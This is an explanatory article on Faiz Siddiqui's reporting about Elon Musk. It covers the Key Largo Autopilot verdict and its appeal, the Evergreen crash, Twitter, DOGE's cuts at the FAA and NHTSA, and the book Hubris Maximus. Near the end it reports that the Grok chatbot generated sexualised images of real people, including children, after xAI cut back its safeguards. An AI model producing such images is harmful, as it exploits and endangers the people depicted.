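The plaintiffs argued that the 2019 Model S should have had a geofence, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, objects that none of these was standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false stops. These are a real problem, as Tesla owners' complaints about phantom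 braking show, but this objection does not apply to a geofence.

After a three-week trial, the jury took less than a day to find McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would set back automotive safety, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

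Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement that could have avoided the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Angulo and Neima Benavides, Benavides Leon's sister, told the *Post* that they had also passed up "a lot of money" from Tesla because they wanted the public to know how the company had treated them.

The verdict supports the *Post*'s questioning of where Autopilot should work only indirectly, because jurors heard the geofencing argument together with the other alleged defects, the warnings, Musk's public statements and the fight over the snapshot. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the data dispute probably had a "significant impact" on the result. Tesla later settled a series of other cases and retired the name Autopilot, according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot"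 Crash* (2026).

### The appeal

On 29 August 2025, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and that the jury should not have heard about the missing data, Musk's statements or dissimilar accidents. Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

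The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Tesla says Florida law caps them at three times the compensation it owes, and that the Constitution allows no more than an equal amount. Tesla owes $43 million in compensation, so the first limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million, and the second to about $86 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, but ask for the three-to-one limit if it won't.

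Tesla's supporters also argue that there should be no punitive damages at all, citing Banner's case. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group, says the facts of the two cases are "materially similar": Autopilot met industry standards, Tesla had tried to reduce misuse, and somebody else was mainly at fault. The facts are similar, but the cases had reached different stages. The Florida court was deciding, before any trial, whether Banner's estate could add a punitive claim, whereas the Key Largo jury had heard three weeks of evidence.

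The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and there was no news of a ruling by early December 2026.

### Evergreen: a crash without data

Both sides eventually agreed that Autopilot was on in the Key Largo crash, but it is uncertain whether Tesla's driver-assistance software was on in the crash in Evergreen, Colorado. Hans von Ohain, a Tesla recruiter who admired Musk, died there in 2022 when his Model 3 left a mountain road, hit a tree and burned. The Washington Post's *Tesla worker killed in fiery crash may be first 'Full Self-Driving' fatality* (2024) set out the evidence that Full Self-Driving was on.

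Much of the Post's account of the Evergreen crash comes from von Ohain's passenger, Erik Rossiter, who survived. Rossiter told emergency responders that von Ohain was using an "auto-drive feature" that "just ran straight off the road". He also said that on the drive to a golf course earlier that day, the car kept swerving on bends while the software was steering, and von Ohain had to pull it back. Von Ohain's widow, Nora Bass, said he used Full Self-Driving almost every time he drove. The reporters saw a purchase order showing that he had received it free as a Tesla employee.

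Sergeant Robert Madden, who oversaw the Colorado State Patrol's investigation, found no skid marks, but he did find tyre marks showing that the motor had kept driving the wheels after the impact. Madden thought this was consistent with a driver-assistance system being on, though it is just as consistent with a very drunk driver. Von Ohain had a blood alcohol level of 0.26, more than three times the legal limit, after an afternoon of golf and drinking. Rossiter's level was similar, and he could remember only fragments of the crash.

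The fire destroyed the car's data, and Tesla said it had received none over the air. Tesla still reported the crash to NHTSA as one in which a driver-assistance feature had been in use. Although Tesla had reason to deny this, its report may not be independent confirmation. Tesla had learned of the crash from an unspecified "complaint" and may have been repeating what Rossiter or somebody close to the case had said. NHTSA could not tell whether the feature was Full Self-Driving or Autopilot.

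Tesla did not answer the *Post*'s questions before publication. Musk replied afterwards on X that von Ohain had not been using Full Self-Driving because the software had never been downloaded to his car. If so, Bass and Rossiter were both wrong, though they could have mistaken Autopilot for Full Self-Driving. The purchase order shows that von Ohain was entitled to the software but not that he had installed it, so it doesn't refute Musk. A download record could settle the matter, but Musk did not include one in his post.

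The *Post*'s headline said that the crash "may be" the first Full Self-Driving death, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Some driver-assistance feature was probably on, and quite plausibly it was Full Self-Driving. It is much less certain that the software steered the car off the road. Ed Walters, who teaches autonomous-vehicle law at Georgetown University, pointed out that von Ohain had managed to correct the car when he was sober. Bass could not find a lawyer to take the case because her husband had been drunk.

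Madden closed his investigation without determining whether Full Self-Driving had played a role. He thought von Ohain would probably have survived the impact, but the fire, fed by thousands of battery cells under the floor, killed him.

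## Musk beyond the car: Twitter, DOGE and Hubris Maximus

Siddiqui had covered Musk mainly as the head of Tesla until April 2022, when Musk agreed to buy Twitter, which he later renamed X, for $44 billion. Over the next three years Siddiqui reported on Musk's work in social media and then in the federal government, and wrote a book about him.

### Twitter

Siddiqui broke the news that Musk was trying to get out of the Twitter deal a day before Musk announced it, according to a memo by *Post* editors that Roush published in 2024. The editors also credit him with breaking the news of Musk's plans to gut the workforce. After Musk took over in October 2022, Siddiqui reported that Musk had immediately fired the top executives. He later reported that Musk had sent staff a midnight ultimatum to commit to an "extremely hardcore" culture.

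Events soon confirmed the main points. A one-day lead matters more to rival newspapers than to readers, but it suggests that Siddiqui had sources close to the deal. The story about staff cuts was probably more useful to the public, because employees learned of a plan while they could still prepare for it.

### DOGE and the agencies that regulate Musk

As head of DOGE, Musk was cutting agencies that regulated his own companies. One was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control and oversees launches by SpaceX, his rocket company.

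On 26 February 2025 the *Post* published a story by Ian Duncan, Hannah Natanson, Lori Aratani and Siddiqui. Two sources told them that the FAA was considering cancelling a $2.4 billion contract with Verizon and giving the work to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet business, according to Santa Clara University's *FAA Targeting Verizon Contract in Favor of Musk's Starlink*. The contract was to overhaul the communications system that air traffic control depends on. John Pelissero, who directs the university's government ethics programme, told the *Post* that Musk's company appeared to be benefiting from his position in DOGE and his closeness to Trump.

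Two days later, Senators Adam Schiff and Tammy Duckworth cited the story in a letter to the heads of NASA and the FAA (Sen. Tammy Duckworth's office, 2025). They asked for records of any contact with Musk or DOGE about his companies, and repeated the story's detail that several SpaceX employees had joined the FAA. In a letter of 7 March, House members acknowledged that Starlink had denied trying to take over the contract (Rep. Julia Brownley's office, 2025).

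A federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for government employees to take a personal and substantial part in a matter that affects their own finances. Musk had an obvious financial interest in Starlink, but Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, which cited the same story in a letter to investigators, acknowledged that the extent of his participation in the FAA's decision, "if any", was unclear.

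Musk had put public pressure on the FAA, posting on X on 24 February that "the Verizon system is not working" and was putting air travellers at serious risk. The FAA said the same day that it was considering Starlink for more reliable weather information, and it had already installed a few terminals in New Jersey and Alaska. The agency had therefore confirmed a small trial, but the much bigger claim about the Verizon contract depended on anonymous sources. The story is good evidence that officials were discussing a switch, but it did not show that Musk had ordered one or that Verizon had lost the work.

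Another *Post* story that month was about NHTSA, which investigates Tesla. It may not be Siddiqui's work, because news outlets that repeated it credited the newspaper without naming the reporters. DOGE had cut three of roughly seven people from a unit that oversees autonomous vehicle safety, while the agency as a whole was losing about 10 per cent of its staff. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*, one of the fired engineers said very few people in government could properly assess the safety of Tesla's vehicles, and "now it's almost nonexistent".

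DOGE was firing probationary employees across the government, which may explain why the unit lost three of its seven people. The unit was new, so several of its members were still on probation. The loss looks like retaliation, but the fired workers did not believe that DOGE had targeted them for examining driverless cars, as Reuters' Ismail Shakil noted. NHTSA said it would "enforce the law on all manufacturers", Fortune (2025) reported.

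Whatever the motive, the cuts weakened an agency that sees crash details Tesla keeps from the public. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell later said that NHTSA had lost a quarter of its employees through DOGE cuts and that its Office of Automation had at one point shrunk to four people.

### The argument of *Hubris Maximus*

St. Martin's Press published the 336-page *Hubris Maximus: The Shattering of Elon Musk* on 22 April 2025, while Musk was still at DOGE. Siddiqui argues that the habits that made Musk successful also put his companies at risk, and he begins with money. In 2017 Musk proposed a new pay deal at Tesla that would reward him with stock options as the company's market value rose. Sam Finnemore wrote in his *New Zealand Listener* review, *Book of the day* (2025), that the options were worth hundreds of times the pay of the next-highest-paid tech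 executive.

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so when the share price rises, the option's value rises by a larger percentage. A hypothetical option to buy at $20 is worth $10 when the share trades at $30 and $80 when it trades at $100, so its value goes up eightfold while the share price a little more than triples.

Musk therefore had a strong incentive to keep the share price climbing, and his fame helped him do it. Bold promises attracted investors, and the rising price made him richer and more famous, which gave his next promise a bigger audience. Siddiqui criticises the deal for binding Musk and Tesla's future to each other. The deal can be defended on the grounds that shareholders gained too and that the options rewarded Musk only if they did, though this defence is weaker when the share price depends on products that don't work yet.

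In August 2018, Musk tweeted that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured", which he did not. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, sued him, and in the settlement he gave up the chairmanship of Tesla's board. He stayed on as chief executive and kept control of the company. The same summer, he sent a "kid-size submarine" to help rescue a youth football team from a flooded cave in Thailand, but it was too big for the passages. Publishers Weekly's review of *Hubris Maximus* (2025) gives the submarine as an example of Siddiqui's claim that Musk routinely promises more than he delivers.

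Siddiqui's example from the pandemic is Musk's promise to make ventilators in Tesla's factories, which he broke in 2020. The submarine and the ventilators are fairly weak evidence about how Musk ran his businesses, since both were offers of help outside them. His decision in the same period to drop radar, over some engineers' objections, is a better example because it affected what Tesla sold. Musk also became the richest person in the world on paper during these years, so investors were hardly punishing him for broken promises.

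Musk agreed to buy Twitter, the platform that had let him, in Siddiqui's phrase, "write one's own hagiography". When Tesla's shares fell by nearly 30 per cent, he tried to get out of the deal by alleging that Twitter had misled him about the number of spam accounts. Siddiqui thinks the fall in the share price was the real reason. The timing makes that plausible, but other technology shares were also falling that spring, so the Twitter deal can't account for the whole drop.

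Almost two-thirds of the book is about Tesla, including the crashes, the company's fights with safety regulators and Musk's disdain for experts who disagreed with him. Much of this comes from Siddiqui's newspaper work, which he cites in the endnotes along with other reporters' stories and many posts on X. He treats self-driving as one of Musk's largest bets, comparable to SpaceX's rockets and the purchase of Twitter. He told Nebraska Public Media that rival carmakers have not embraced Tesla's approach, so success could be "a major coup" and failure could drag the company down (*UNL graduate publishes book about Elon Musk's life and career*, 2025).

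This helps explain why Musk kept going, but a bet on self-driving software endangers people in a way that a bet on a social network doesn't. If Twitter loses value, the losses fall mostly on its owners and lenders. A driver-assistance system on public roads also endangers people who never agreed to the bet, such as Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside their parked car in Key Largo.

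### Reviews

Reviewers liked the reporting more than the storytelling. Publishers Weekly praised the "meticulous reportage" but thought the book lacked the novelistic detail and pace of Kurt Wagner's *Battle for the Bird*. The comparison is a bit unfair, because Wagner wrote about Twitter and Siddiqui wrote mostly about Tesla.

Finnemore found the introduction "eloquent and devastating" and Siddiqui's diligence hard to fault. But he wrote that the chapters overlap and repeat one another, as if Siddiqui had assembled them from separate pieces of reporting, and that the loose chronology gets in the way of a close study of Musk's psychology. He also wanted more about what it was like to report on Musk. He did think the focus on Tesla protected the book from the common complaint that journalists took a critical interest in Musk only after he bought their favourite social network.

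Kirkus Reviews called the book timely and "a revealing portrait" of a man whom Siddiqui considers "inevitable", as quoted in BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of Hubris Maximus by Faiz Siddiqui*. The page also has enthusiastic endorsements from the writers Bradley Hope and Taylor Lorenz. Publishers collect endorsements to sell books, and Lorenz's "electrifying masterpiece" is far warmer than anything in the reviews.

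### Was there a shattering?

The Indian newspaper *Business Standard* ran Prosenjit Datta's review of *Hubris Maximus* under a line about how Musk "continues to emerge unscathed", which is at odds with the book's subtitle, *The Shattering of Elon Musk*.

The book's publicity had the same problem. BookBrowse's description advertises a "spectacular public implosion" and calls Musk arguably "the biggest bag-fumbler in human history", meaning the person who has wasted the biggest opportunity. Yet the description on OverDrive, a library e-book service, says that "in the long run, he has only become wealthier", and the publisher Pan Macmillan describes him as "more influential and powerful than ever". The most likely explanation is that the BookBrowse text was written before Trump's election victory in November 2024, because it does not mention Trump or DOGE, while the other two refer to Musk's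 political rise.

"Shattering" was therefore wrong as a claim about Musk's wealth or power on the day the book came out. He was worth more than $350 billion in February 2025, by the estimate in the senators' letter, and he was directing cuts across the federal government. The word suits his reputation much better. In 2024, the *Post*'s editors had already described Siddiqui's subject as "the erosion of Musk's image as an entrepreneurial genius", a more modest claim that is easier to defend.

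Events since publication have mostly followed the same pattern. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and was trading insults with Trump within a week, but they had reconciled by late September. In August the jury in the Key Largo case ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. That is a large judgment for a single crash, but it equals only about 0.07 per cent of Musk's fortune that February, and Tesla would pay it. In November Tesla's shareholders approved a new pay plan for Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion and ties him to the company even more tightly than the deal Siddiqui had criticised.

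Tesla has also moved ahead with self-driving, putting its driverless Cybercab into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA is investigating whether the company was right to certify that the vehicle meets all federal safety standards. Those standards mostly cover a vehicle's equipment and how it protects people in a crash, so meeting them would not show that the software drives safely.

The strongest support since publication for Siddiqui's account of how Musk runs a company comes from his own later reporting. In early 2026 he, Nitasha Tiku and Elizabeth Dwoskin investigated Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, xAI, after it had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Their sources included at least seven anonymous former employees of X or xAI, as well as leaked documents. According to Io Dodds, in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, the sources alleged that:

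- Musk spent huge amounts of time at xAI's offices in about May and June 2025, pressing staff to increase user engagement.
- He told engineers to lean into sexual features, and the company cut back its safeguards against sexual material.
- The safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, and managers did not heed its warnings.
- The resulting flood of pornography overwhelmed content moderators, whose numbers Musk had already cut after buying Twitter.

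Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". xAI said it would block sexualised images of real people in countries where they were illegal, and it was trying to hire more safety experts. The allegations closely resemble the dispute over radar, in which Musk also overruled specialists. Many of the sources were anonymous former employees who may have had grievances, but the documents strengthen the account.

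Grok climbed to sixth place among free iPhone apps in the United States, which Dodds took as a sign that the push had worked. The scandal had also given it weeks of publicity, so the ranking does not show how much the sexual features contributed. People still downloaded the app despite the damage to Musk's reputation.

*Muskism*, a later book by the political economist Quinn Slobodian and the technology journalist Ben Tarnoff, may explain this better. According to the University of Technology Sydney's *Elon Musk is remaking the world like Henry Ford before him* (2026), they compare Musk to Ford, whose mass production changed American government and society for decades, and argue that Musk is building a similarly far-reaching industrial system. Such a system can keep growing while its owner's reputation gets worse. Siddiqui's best argument, about the pay deal, also concerns a system because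 it explains Musk's behaviour by what Tesla paid him to do, whereas the word "Hubris" in his title places more emphasis on Musk's character.

### What Siddiqui has said in interviews

Siddiqui was less severe in an interview than in his book's subtitle. On publication day, Nebraska Public Media asked him whether the public should be concerned about Musk's future actions. He said that somebody involved in so many areas of life could do "a tremendous amount of damage" by making a mistake, but that there was also "a tremendous amount of promise", which was why Musk had inspired so many people.

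Siddiqui's broader concern was the power of the very rich. Musk had shown that a small part of his fortune, spent on elections, could dramatically influence the country's direction, and Siddiqui spoke of "a sort of societal reckoning" with people in that position. He did not propose a remedy, such as limits on political spending or stricter conflict-of-interest rules.

He also stressed how much Musk depends on Tesla, which he called Musk's "economic engine". He said investors had seen the alliance with Trump as good for the company six months earlier, but a key Tesla investor now wanted Musk to leave DOGE. If Tesla got into trouble, he said, much of the rest of Musk's empire would be in question.

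In July 2025, after Musk's quarrel with Trump had begun, the South African broadcaster Stephen Grootes asked Siddiqui about Musk's many disputes. Siddiqui said some seemed petty and did not help Musk's businesses, but Musk pursued them to advance "what he believed was right". He said Musk got away with it because he owned an influential platform and was the richest person in the world (Wagiet, 2025, *Business Book Review*). Musk's wealth and platform also help explain why a damaged reputation has done him so little harm.

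Siddiqui refuses to predict what Musk will do next. He recalled that at the start of 2022 he expected the Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, to be one of the year's main stories, and he doubted that anybody had foreseen the purchase of Twitter. Yet his author's note advises readers that the best guide to Musk's next move is how Musk has "wielded his power all along". Both positions can hold if Musk's past shows how he will behave but not what he will get involved in.

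Siddiqui declined to make a prediction but suggested watching xAI and the brain-implant company Neuralink if Musk returned to his businesses. The *Post* later reported that within weeks Musk was spending huge amounts of time at xAI. Siddiqui discussed xAI only as a business bet, and no interview includes his view on the risks of AI in general.
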